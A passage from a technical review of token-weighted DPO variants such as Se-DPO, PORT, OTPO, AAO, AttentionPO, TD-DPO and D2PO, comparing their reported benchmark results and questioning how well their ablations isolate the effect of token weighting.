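The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and preference labels from the reward model ArmoRM. The version with frozen token weights calculates them once, at the end of the warm-up.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average answer length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
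|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6% | – | – | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 38.2% | 1,837 | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Frozen weights | 41.2% | – | – | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.1% | 1,882 | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 47.4% | 2,215 | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's answers were about 20% longer than DPO's, but correcting for length only reduced its lead on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.8 points to 9.2. With labels from another reward model, PairRM, Se-DPO beat DPO by 5.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard.

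The fall on MT-Bench is also large. With ArmoRM labels, the model scored a full point lower than before preference training, and with PairRM labels it scored 7.4, half a point lower. The PairRM model averaged 9.4 or more in writing, role play, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for DPO, so the scores don't show which skills declined. They are consistent with the model becoming better at the open-ended answers that judges favour and worse at problems with a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues leave this trade-off for future work.

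The DPO and TGDPO scores in these comparisons are identical to those in the TGDPO paper, so Zhao and colleagues probably reused the earlier models or scores. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in software or in the judge.

Two smaller models were trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Se-DPO again beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but scored about the same as TGDPO. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.9 to 8.3 on Llama 3.2 and fell from 8.0 to 7.9 on Gemma 2, so the large drop doesn't always occur.

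Frozen weights hardly improved on DPO, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that the weights must keep changing. But they froze the weights after 4% of training, when the implicit rewards were still tiny and the network had not yet trained. Weights from the end of a completed run would have been a fairer test. The experiment shows that very early weights are poor, but it doesn't rule out other fixed weights.

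The warm-up tests on Llama 3.2 raise another doubt.

| Share of training with equal weights | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.6% | 33.0% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 34.2% | 32.6% | 28.8% |
| 20% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 32.1% | 32.5% | 25.2% |

With a 20% warm-up, Se-DPO scored slightly below DPO's 23.2% on Arena-Hard, although it updates its weights for the remaining 80% of training. A 50% warm-up did better than 20%. This uneven pattern suggests that results vary considerably between training runs, or that Se-DPO's advantage on this model depends on one narrow setting.

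### Can the weights lower the loss by themselves?

When the token weights and the policy are trained on the same loss, the loss can fall because the weights change, even if the policy doesn't improve. Zhao and colleagues worry that the network could shrink all its token weights towards zero. This lowers the loss only when the margin is negative. For example, at a margin of −0.4, setting the weights to zero reduces the loss from 0.913 to 0.693. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly, the network can lower the loss more easily by increasing all the weights.

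Suppose the four tokens in a chosen response have implicit rewards of 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and every token in the rejected response has an implicit reward of 0. The policy is the same in every row of this table:

| Weights on the chosen tokens | Margin | Loss | Does an average of 1 allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.513 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.8 | 0.371 | No |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0.184 | Yes |

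Fixing the average weight prevents the network from raising or lowering all the weights together, but not from moving weight to the tokens with the largest rewards. Se-DPO's network isn't given the sign of a reward or which response a token belongs to, but it can still use this shortcut when the largest rewards already favour the correct ranking.

In the example, shifting the weights also makes the policy learn more about a token it has already changed and less about everything else. The factor σ(−m) falls from 0.40 to 0.17. The first token's push rises from 0.40β to 0.67β, the other three tokens get none, and the total push on the response falls by more than half.

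The published algorithm also does not stop the gradient from passing through the weights into the policy. Training can therefore lower the loss by making some implicit rewards larger and so increasing their weight.

Se-DPO's chat results show that the policy itself changed, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. One could measure the shortcut's contribution by training the network on separate preference pairs, or by testing how far the network can lower the loss while the policy stays frozen.

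Nothing fixes the total of SparsePO's learned masks, so larger masks can lower the loss on every correctly ranked pair. In the dialogue experiment, Christopoulou and colleagues added penalties on the masks and their parameters, which discourage this growth but don't rule it out. ConfPO avoids the problem because its weights add up to 1 and no gradient passes through the selection.

### PORT: ranking tokens within a batch

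Annotators sometimes pick the wrong response, and such a label reverses the gradient. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, look for token weights that limit the damage. They write η for the probability that a pair's label is wrong, and $\delta_t = \rho_t^+ - \rho_t^-$ for the difference between the two log-ratios at position t. Small weights reduce the error from wrong labels but also distort what the model learns from correct ones. Minimising an upper bound on both effects gives

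$$w_t \propto \exp\big( -\lambda\, \eta\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \delta_t \rVert \big)$$

where λ sets the balance between them. The probability η belongs to the whole pair, so weights within a pair differ only because of the size of the gradient. The formula protects the model at the positions where a wrong label would do most harm, but it doesn't identify which words are wrong.

Measuring a gradient for each token would be too expensive, and η is unknown. PORT replaces their product with a comparison of probabilities. It pools all the tokens in a batch of 16 preference pairs and finds the share that have a lower probability than the token in question. With $F_t^+$ and $F_t^-$ for this share in the chosen and rejected responses, the weight is

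$$w_t = s\, e^{-k (F_t^- - F_t^+)}$$

The standard settings are s = 1.5 and k = 0.3. If the rejected token ranks above 80% of the batch and the chosen token above 30%, the weight is 1.29. If the ranks are swapped, the weight is 1.74. Both tokens at a position have the same weight, so a shared prefix still cancels.

The reasoning behind PORT is that a label is more likely to be wrong when the policy gives the rejected token a much higher probability than the chosen one. But the policy may also favour the rejected token because it hasn't yet learned the preference. In that case, PORT reduces the weight on the examples the policy most needs to learn from, while DPO's factor σ(−m) increases it. The difference in rank is also only loosely related to the theoretical quantity it replaces. Their correlation over 8,752 tokens was 0.45, so the difference in rank explains about 20% of the variation.

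Zhu and colleagues tested PORT by reversing labels. The table shows the share of safe answers after they trained models on Anthropic-HH. SamS selects which pairs to train on, and β-DPO adjusts β from batch to batch.

| Method | 20% of labels reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45% | 42% | 38% |
| SamS | 53% | 53% | 46% |
| β-DPO | 54% | 51% | 47% |
| PORT | 56% | 55% | 53% |

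PORT lost 3 points as the share of reversed labels doubled, while DPO lost 7. PORT also did better when the errors were more common in pairs of similar quality, with 49% safe answers compared with 38% for DPO. On AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions, with 30% of labels reversed, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model had a win rate of 67.6% with PORT and 56.8% with DPO. On the newer Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, PORT reached 53.6%, above DPO's 46.3% but slightly below SamS's 53.8%.

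These results support PORT for coping with bad labels, but they are weaker evidence for weighting individual tokens. None of the other methods in the main comparisons weights tokens. At the standard settings, PORT's weights range only from 1.11 to 2.02, so every token counts for more than in DPO. Since PORT doesn't rescale these weights, it partly resembles DPO with a β about 50% higher. A version that gave every token in a pair the average of PORT's weights would show whether differences in weight within a response matter.

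One experiment suggests that much of the effect is on whole pairs. Zhu and colleagues split 128 pairs in half by how clearly the starting model favoured the chosen response. The loss fell at nearly the same rate in both halves under DPO, but under PORT it fell much faster in the half with the clearer preference. Larger weights on those pairs partly guarantee this, because they raise the margin even when the policy is the same.

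PORT and ConfPO treat unlikely tokens in the chosen response in opposite ways:

| Token | ConfPO | PORT, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, in the chosen response | Keeps it | Lowers its weight |
| Likely, in the chosen response | Drops it | Raises its weight |
| Unlikely, in the rejected response | Keeps it | Raises its weight |
| Likely, in the rejected response | Drops it | Lowers its weight |

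Differences in the data may explain why both papers report gains. Yoon and colleagues left their dataset labels unchanged, while PORT's main tests used data with at least 20% of the labels reversed. An unlikely word in the chosen response can teach the model something new if the label is right, but it does more damage than a predictable word if the label is wrong.

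## Should the weights follow where the two responses differ?

Lining up the two responses shows which words they share. Some methods that base token weights on this comparison emphasise the differences, on the grounds that words appearing in both responses can't explain why one was preferred. Others emphasise the parts that correspond, on the grounds that only similar things can be compared.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. The chosen response answers "Paris" and adds a remark about art. The rejected one answers "Paris, I guess" and lists writers born there. Emphasising differences puts most of the weight on "I guess", the remark about art and the list of writers. Emphasising correspondence puts most of it on the two answers and ignores much of the extra material.

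### OTPO: matching tokens by their meaning

Li and colleagues, who wrote down the general weighted loss, designed their own method, OTPO, to give more weight to tokens that correspond across the two responses. They argue that an answer can be phrased in many ways, so whatever appears in both responses is probably relevant to the question. They compare this to majority voting, and expect it to work best when the same model wrote both responses.

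OTPO first rewrites the margin as a sum over all pairs of one chosen and one rejected token:

$$m = \beta \sum_i \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}\, (\rho_i^+ - \rho_j^-)$$

$\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight on the comparison between chosen token i and rejected token j. A token's own weight is the sum of the weights on all its comparisons:

$$w_i^+ = \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}, \qquad w_j^- = \sum_i \Gamma_{ij}$$

To find Γ, OTPO uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Here the cost $M_{ij}$ is the distance between the two tokens' hidden states in the model's last layer. Hidden states depend on the preceding text, so the same word can have different hidden states in the two responses. OTPO then minimises

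$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} M_{ij} + \epsilon_1 \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} \log \Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2 \big[ \mathrm{KL}(w^+ \,\|\, \mathbf{1}) + \mathrm{KL}(w^- \,\|\, \mathbf{1}) \big]$$

The first term favours comparisons between similar tokens. The second spreads the weight over more comparisons, and the third keeps the token weights close to DPO's value of 1. OTPO uses unbalanced optimal transport, which lets a token with no good match lose weight, whereas ordinary optimal transport would fix every token's weight in advance. OTPO then rescales the weights so that each response's total weight equals the length of the shorter response.

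Take "offered 38k" as the chosen response and "was offered 250k" as the rejected one, with each word or amount as one token. Suppose the distance is 1 between the two occurrences of "offered", 2 between the two amounts, and 3 for every other combination. With $\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_2 = 1$, the rescaled plan is as follows (rounded):

| | "was" | "offered" | "250k" | Weight of the chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
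| "offered" | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 1.12 |
| "38k" | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weight of the rejected token | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.64 | |

Splitting the same totals equally would give each chosen token a weight of 1 and each rejected token 0.67. Compared with an equal split, "offered" gains weight in both responses and "was" loses the most. The amounts also lose weight, although they make one summary right and the other wrong. They would have the same weight as "offered" only if the model represented them as equally close.

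Another weakness of OTPO is that it tends to give large weights to tokens in a shared prefix, because their hidden states are identical in both responses and the distance between them is zero. The upward and downward updates to these tokens' probabilities mostly cancel, so part of OTPO's fixed total weight goes to tokens that contribute little to training.

### How much of OTPO's gain comes from the matching?

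On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, OTPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 48.1% to 53.4%. Li and colleagues also tested versions that separate the total weight from its distribution:

| Weights within a response | Total weight of each response | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (DPO) | Its own length | 48.1% | 51.5% | 2,168 |
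| From optimal transport | Its own length | 48.5% | 52.1% | 2,167 |
| Equal | The shorter length | 52.6% | 46.4% | 1,796 |
| From optimal transport (OTPO) | The shorter length | 53.4% | 47.6% | 1,791 |

Changing the total adds 4.5 to 4.9 points to the length-controlled rate, while changing the distribution adds 0.4 to 0.8 points, which is less than the benchmark's sampling error. Most of OTPO's gain therefore comes from correcting the length imbalance. SamPO, which equalises the totals by dropping random tokens from the longer response, reached 52.2%.

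OTPO also had the highest length-controlled rate in three other combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over DPO was only 0.5 to 1.7 points. Li and colleagues report that all these results are significantly better than the other methods' with 99% confidence. That is hard to believe for the smallest lead over the runner-up, 0.2 points.

OTPO did better on summaries of Reddit posts, where its win rate against the starting model was 8.6 points above SamPO's. The test counted every summary above a certain length as a loss, so the gap partly reflects OTPO's control of length.

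When Huang and colleagues trained the same Llama model with OTPO, it scored 2.2 points higher than with DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but 1.4 points lower on Arena-Hard.

### AAO: reducing the weight of tokens with a close match

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), do the opposite and reduce the weight of any token that has a close match in the other response. They call such tokens ambiguous because DPO raises their probability in one response and lowers it in the other. They think this conflict makes training less effective.

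Their analysis only partly supports this. They show that the two pushes nearly cancel when the contexts are similar. In a shared prefix, they cancel exactly. Lowering the weights in these cases therefore changes very little. It makes a difference only where the contexts differ enough that the pushes don't cancel, and there the token's probability may need to change differently in each context.

AAO compares the tokens' input embeddings, which are their fixed vectors before the model processes any context. Each token's score $s_t$ is its highest cosine similarity to any token in the other response, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The published formula rescales each token's similarities by that token's own minimum and maximum, so every token would score 1. The method makes sense only if the rescaling uses the minimum and maximum across tokens, as the accompanying text implies.

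Two thresholds, a and b, with a greater than b, then determine the weight:

$$w_t = \begin{cases} (1 - s_t)^2 & \text{if } s_t > a \\ 1 & \text{if } b \le s_t \le a \\ 1 + s_t & \text{if } s_t < b \end{cases}$$

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, for example, the weights are:

| Score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 |

A token that resembles nothing in the other response keeps a weight of 1, while a token just below the lower threshold gets 1.39. This contradicts the aim of emphasising the most distinctive tokens.

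Ignoring context creates a larger problem. Suppose the correct answer is "5 apples and 7 pears" and the wrong one is "7 apples and 5 pears". Every token appears in both answers, so AAO gives every token a score of 1 and a weight of 0, including the numbers, which are the only error. In a long response, a wrong number can lose its weight because the same number appears somewhere in the other response. OTPO's hidden states can at least distinguish the two uses.

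### Does AAO's gain come from its weights?

A small network sets the thresholds from the model's output scores. To help train this network, Li and colleagues add two terms to the loss. One reduces the average cosine similarity between the weighted representations of the chosen and rejected tokens, and the other is the negative log-probability of the chosen response.

As written, neither term can train the thresholds. Multiplying a vector by a positive weight doesn't change its cosine similarity to another vector, so the weights cancel out of the first term. The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which doesn't include the weights, so it can only have an effect by training the policy directly.

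If cDPO's loss includes a supervised term, that term could easily dominate the preference term. It weights the gradient of each chosen token's log-probability by 1, while DPO with β = 0.1 starts with a weight of 0.05. The supervised term could explain most of cDPO's lead over DPO, and the same may be true of AAO.

The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, followed by Arena-Hard scores, in percent.

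| Method | Llama 3.1 base, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 instruction-tuned | Mistral base, 7 billion | Mistral instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.5, 26.0 | 45.9, 29.6 | 20.5, 8.1 | 32.6, 17.0 |
| DPO with random weights | 19.1, 25.4 | 36.4, 27.9 | 17.7, 8.6 | 30.1, 16.8 |
| SimPO | 27.5, 30.6 | 47.5, 33.5 | 24.4, 9.7 | 35.9, 22.6 |
| AAO | 28.4, 41.0 | 48.1, 42.7 | 25.0, 13.6 | 36.7, 24.2 |

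AAO has the highest score in every column. Its lead over SimPO is less than one point each time on AlpacaEval 2, but reaches 10.4 points on Arena-Hard. Longer answers may explain some of the Arena-Hard lead on the Llama base model, where AAO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12 points above its length-controlled rate. They are less likely to explain it on the instruction-tuned Llama model, where the raw rate was below the length-controlled rate.

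Random weights did worse than equal ones on AlpacaEval 2, so AAO's gain doesn't come from unequal weights alone. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token choice, because AAO's weights also change each response's total, and the extra loss terms may cause some of the gain. Equal weights with the same extra terms would be a better control. A later re-run of AAO is another check on these scores.

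### AttentionPO: using the model's attention as a judge

AttentionPO uses the model's own attention to find the important tokens, whether or not the responses share them. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's calculation at the current position. Huang and colleagues give the starting model both responses without their labels and measure the attention from its one-letter verdict to every token in them. They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the results, because models often favour the response in a particular position. The method requires two extra forward passes per pair and no other model.

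A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that calculate attention separately. AttentionPO averages the attention across the heads in the last layer. It then rescales this average so that the token weights in each response add up to that response's length, and uses these weights in the TwDPO loss.

Language models tend to attend heavily to the first token of a response, whatever that token is. The first token received 8.3% of the attention on average in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model and 12.6% in the fine-tuned base model. In responses of at least five tokens, AttentionPO therefore resets the first token's weight to 1 and rescales the others.

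Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average weights, including "True", "Yes", "No" and "doesn", and note that many express a judgement or a negation. But the averages use each token's share of the attention in its response, and shares are larger in short responses. In a two-token answer, the average share is 50%. "Ye" averaged 82% in rejected responses to the base model, which is possible only if it usually made up most of the answer or received most of the attention in it. Multiplying the shares by response length would give a fairer list.

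### Do AttentionPO's weights matter?

The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with weights from several sources.

| Source of the weights | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (DPO) | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| AttentionPO, first token not reset | 61.1% | 57.3% | 6.93 | 51.6% |
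| Attention combined across all layers | 54.8% | 54.9% | 6.71 | 48.2% |
| Attention of the fine-tuned base model | 48.5% | 44.7% | 6.99 | 45.7% |
| Importance scores that the model writes out | 58.0% | 57.8% | 6.89 | 61.4% |

AttentionPO beat DPO by a large margin on AlpacaEval 2 but did slightly worse on Arena-Hard. The comparison is also poorly controlled, because Huang and colleagues took the DPO model from an earlier study and don't report a run with equal token weights and AttentionPO's settings.

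Swapping in attention from the fine-tuned base model lowers the length-controlled win rate by 12 points, to about DPO's level, even though the total weight stays the same. This is better evidence that the distribution of weight matters. Using the instruction-tuned model's attention for the base model raised the base model's Arena-Hard score from 49.7% to 58.2%. These runs show that one set of weights can be much better than another, but they don't show that the better set identifies the decisive tokens.

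The first layer's performance casts doubt on the idea that the useful information comes from judging the responses. Of the five layers tested, the last worked best, but the first did better than those in the middle. In the first layer, the model has not yet combined information from different words, so a token's attention depends on which token it is and its position, and can't reflect a comparison of the two responses.

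The written scores are a more direct form of self-judgement. The model had trouble reproducing the responses accurately, so only about 10,000 of 60,000 pairs were usable, and training made five passes over them instead of one. The Arena-Hard score was still 9 points higher than AttentionPO's. The written scores covered phrases rather than single tokens, so precise weights for individual tokens may not be necessary.

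Restoring the attention on the first token lowered three of the scores slightly and raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.4 points, although the paper claims that it did worse on every benchmark.

With the fine-tuned base model, AttentionPO scored 11 points above DPO on Arena-Hard but 1.3 points below it on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Its Arena-Hard answers were 26% longer than DPO's, so length may account for part of that gain.

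### TD-DPO: smaller weights for shared tokens

In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese-language models to act as therapists in practice conversations with autistic children, a task where the difference between the two responses is what the model has to learn. When a child gives a wrong answer, the therapist should repeat or simplify the question rather than confirm the answer. Models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with the child's mistake or following the child to another subject.

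To create preference pairs, GPT-4.1 wrote wrong or evasive answers for the child, and a therapist model replied. GPT-4.1 then judged the reply and made the smallest edit that would turn a sycophantic reply into a proper one, or the reverse. After an expert removed unsuitable examples, 912 pairs remained for training and 182 for testing.

TD-DPO finds the longest stretch of text that both responses contain, then repeats the search in the text on either side until it finds no more matches. Anything left over counts as different. Because this procedure takes word order into account, it would correctly mark the numbers in "5 apples and 7 pears" and "7 apples and 5 pears" as different. In the rejected response, different tokens get a weight of 2 and shared tokens a weight of 0.5. Every token in the chosen response keeps a weight of 1.

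The main measure is the non-sycophancy rate (NSR), the percentage of test replies that neither confirm the child's mistake nor follow the change of subject. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an NSR of 58.2% after supervised training on therapy conversations, 86.8% after DPO and 92.3% after TD-DPO. A human expert's ratings gave an NSR of 87.9% for DPO and 92.9% for TD-DPO. On two other models, also judged by GPT-4.1, the NSR was 9 to 10 points higher with TD-DPO than with DPO.

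TD-DPO also had fewer side effects. DPO nearly doubled the length of replies to the test conversations and made them repetitive. In one case, when the child said that excavators have wings, the DPO model corrected this but then asked many times what type of machine it was. On reference replies, both methods changed the probabilities of the differing tokens by similar amounts, but DPO changed those of the shared tokens more than TD-DPO did.

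Some comparisons with other methods are less informative because Lai and colleagues used β = 0.08 for all of them, far below the usual values for SimPO and ConfPO. They report that weights of 2 and 0.5 gave the highest NSR on the benchmark. If they chose these weights using the same 182 conversations, the final score is somewhat optimistic.

### What happens when shared tokens get no weight?

Lai and colleagues tested whether only the differences matter by giving shared tokens a weight of zero in both responses, rather than a reduced weight. The NSR fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and the replies became longer and more repetitive than with TD-DPO. They conclude that shared tokens keep the model's language stable.

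Other versions of the method help interpret this result. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in a reply that repeat an earlier one. The net weight is for a token in a shared prefix.

| Version | Weight of shared tokens, chosen and rejected | Net weight | NSR | Average tokens | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-DPO | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 92.31 | 7.75 | 0.33% |
| Same weights in both responses | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 90.11 | 11.00 | 1.41% |
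| Full masking | 0 and 0 | 0 | 87.91 | 9.32 | 0.45% |
| DPO | 1 and 1 | 0 | 86.81 | 17.76 | 4.13% |
| Unequal weights in the chosen response only | 0.5 and 1 | −0.5 | 80.77 | 17.16 | 5.28% |

TD-DPO weights only the rejected response, while full masking affects both, so they differ in more than the weight of shared tokens. The version with the same weights in both responses is a closer comparison. Compared with that version, masking lowered NSR by 2.2 points, or four of the 182 replies, but made the replies shorter and less repetitive. Even TD-DPO and masking differ by only eight replies. The test therefore gives modest evidence that shared tokens help reduce sycophancy, and little evidence that keeping them in both responses prevents repetition.

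Masking also kept most of the improvement in language over DPO. Its replies were about half as long as DPO's, with almost 90% less repetition and a slightly higher NSR. Dropping the shared tokens worked much better than weighting all tokens equally, at least on this task.

### Why shared tokens may still be useful

The net weights may explain the best and worst results in the table. TD-DPO pushes shared tokens up harder in the chosen response than it pushes them down in the rejected one, so it includes a mild form of supervised training on ordinary therapeutic language. Weighting only the chosen response reverses the balance and pushes that language down, which may be why the model loses fluency. This balance is exact only in a shared prefix, but later tokens should behave similarly when their contexts are alike.

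It can also explain the anchor. Suppose an update meant for a different token lowers the probability of a shared word. With full masking, this fall doesn't affect the loss. With equal weights, equal falls in the two responses cancel out of the margin, so they don't affect the loss either. In TD-DPO, the fall in the chosen response counts twice as much as the fall in the rejected one, so the margin drops and training pushes the word's probability back up.

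Shared tokens after the first difference can carry useful information too. Suppose the chosen reply is "Look again. What colour is an apple?" and the rejected one is "That's right! What colour is an apple?" Both contain the same question, but repeating it is the correct next step only after "Look again." Masking the shared tokens trains the model to begin with the correction but doesn't teach it to repeat the question afterwards.

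The model must also learn when to stop. At the end of the reference replies, DPO models gave the end-of-response token a lower probability than the model did before preference training, while TD-DPO kept it at about the earlier level. Every response ends with this token. If TD-DPO counts it as shared, the penalty on it in the rejected response is half as large as in DPO, which would help keep the token's probability from falling.

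TD-DPO's higher NSR may also have a simpler cause. If 40% of a rejected response's tokens are shared, its average token weight is 1.4, so training pushes the whole response down harder than DPO does. Lai and colleagues did not test a uniform weight of 1.4 on all the rejected tokens.

They did, however, train models with OTPO on the same pairs. OTPO's NSR was 3.3 points above DPO's on Qwen2.5 and identical to DPO's on the other two models, even though OTPO gives more weight to tokens that correspond, which should work badly when small edits determine which response is preferred. Its replies were also less repetitive than DPO's on Qwen2.5. Two nearly opposite ways of choosing tokens can therefore both match or beat equal weights, perhaps because both also change the total weight of the responses. But OTPO made the reference replies from ordinary therapy conversations much less probable than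 DPO or TD-DPO did, so its better replies came with a larger change to the model's existing language.

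## Can a fixed rule of position or word frequency do the job?

Developers can also weight tokens by a rule fixed before training, based on a token's position, the length of its response or how common the token is. Such a rule needs no extra model, and its weights don't depend on whether a token was right or wrong. Fixed rules are also a useful baseline, because estimated weights add little if they perform no better.

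### D2PO: weights that shrink with position

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, proposed D2PO, which multiplies the log-ratio at position t by γ to the power t:

$$m = \beta \left( \sum_t \gamma^t \rho_t^+ - \sum_t \gamma^t \rho_t^- \right)$$

When γ is below 1, the earliest tokens get the most weight. The table shows the weights for several values of γ, along with length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for two models. Both models were trained with β = 0.1 on responses they had generated.

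| γ | Weight at position 10 | Position 100 | Position 500 | Llama 3, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | less than 0.00001 | 51.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.00004 | 53.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 47.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.70 | 145 | 38.3% | 48.1% |

Both models did best with γ = 0.98. The weights then add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) = 50, however long the response is. Tokens at the same position have the same weight in both responses, so a shared prefix still cancels. But the best rate of decay depends on the data. γ = 0.95 gave the highest Arena-Hard scores when the models trained on the original responses in UltraFeedback.

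D2PO's derivation assumes that annotators prefer the response with the larger discounted reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(c_t, y_t)$. The value terms then cancel as in DPO, which leaves this loss. But the same loss follows from a KL penalty whose weight shrinks by a factor of γ at each position, so the derivation doesn't show that early tokens matter more.

Shao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reward lost by discounting. One term of the bound falls as γ rises and the other grows. The sum of two such terms can have its minimum at either end, so this doesn't establish their conclusion that the best γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The bound is also very loose. Suppose a response has 400 tokens, each token's reward lies between −R and R, and the policy's total variation distance from the best policy is 0.01. The bound is then lowest near γ = 0.98, at 750R, while the total rewards of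 any two policies can differ by at most 800R.

### How much of D2PO's gain comes from position?

D2PO changes each response's total weight as well as how that weight is distributed across tokens. By default, it counts positions from the start of the prompt, so a longer prompt lowers every weight in the response. After a 114-token prompt, the first response token has a weight of 0.1 at γ = 0.98, which has the same effect on that token as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01. Counting from the start of the response also beat DPO, but did much worse than the default. Prompt length is no guide to which response tokens were decisive, so this result suggests that the total weight matters a great deal.

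The same problem affects the test with γ above 1, which Shao and colleagues take as evidence that early tokens are important. With γ = 1.01, a 300-token response after a 100-token prompt has a total weight of about 5,100 instead of 300. That resembles DPO with a β 17 times as large, which would keep the policy close to its starting point. The two models did score close to their levels before training, 40.1% and 47.2%.

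Running DPO with a smaller β gives a better comparison. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, followed by Arena-Hard scores, in percent.

| Model | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D2PO, β = 0.1, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 47.6, 42.4 | 49.9, 45.2 | 53.5, 47.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 53.4, 56.7 | 57.1, 65.2 | 59.7, 66.4 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 53.3, 59.0 | 57.3, 63.6 | 62.1, 62.3 |
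| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 53.7, 71.2 | 59.1, 78.6 | 60.5, 79.8 |

D2PO's main reported gains are over DPO with β = 0.1. When DPO uses β = 0.01 instead, D2PO's average lead falls from 7.0 points to 3.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 6.6 to 0.8 on Arena-Hard. D2PO still leads on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models, so the decay probably does more than lower the total weight on the tokens.

Other forms of decay fit the same explanation. On the smaller Gemma model, keeping only an initial fraction of each response gave a win rate of 54.7%, and linearly decreasing weights gave 54.5%. Under both rules, the total weight grows in proportion to response length. Weights of $1/t^\gamma$, whose total grows more slowly, reached 57.7% and the highest Arena-Hard score, 71.2%.

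D2PO also preserved other skills better than DPO did. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Llama model scored 61.7% before preference training, 56.7% after DPO and 61.4% after D2PO. Its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 78.5% to 70.5% with DPO and to 72.0% with D2PO. The comparison includes only one DPO run per model, so it doesn't show whether DPO with another β would have preserved these skills as well as D2PO did.

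### How much of a response can training ignore?

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every preference pair to the same percentage of their original length. They used the shortened pairs to train reward models and to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO. The first four rows show the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The last row shows the DPO model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

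| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP, written by people | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO on Skywork | 24.9% | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 21.1% |

Removing the second half of each response lowered scores by at most 0.6 points. Keeping only a quarter of each response lowered the reward models' scores by 3 to 10 points and erased DPO's entire 3.5-point gain over the Llama model's pre-training score of 21.5%. Because that gain was so small, the DPO test can't detect small losses.

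The overall accuracies don't show large changes in both directions within categories. With only the first half of each Skywork response, accuracy on chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. With RLHFlow data, accuracy on reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. The first half can't contain more information than the whole response, so either training on the second half made the model worse at reasoning, or the results vary a lot between training runs.

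Cutting the same percentage of tokens from both responses also preserves their relative length. If one response is twice as long as the other, it is still twice as long after both lose half their tokens. A reward model can therefore still use length to predict the preference, even when the text that explains the preference is gone.

In a separate test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained on the first 10% of each response ranked an average of 70.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 88% for models trained on full responses and 50% for guessing. The opening therefore carries some information about the preference, but much less than the full response.

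### Do early tokens decide the preference or steer what follows?

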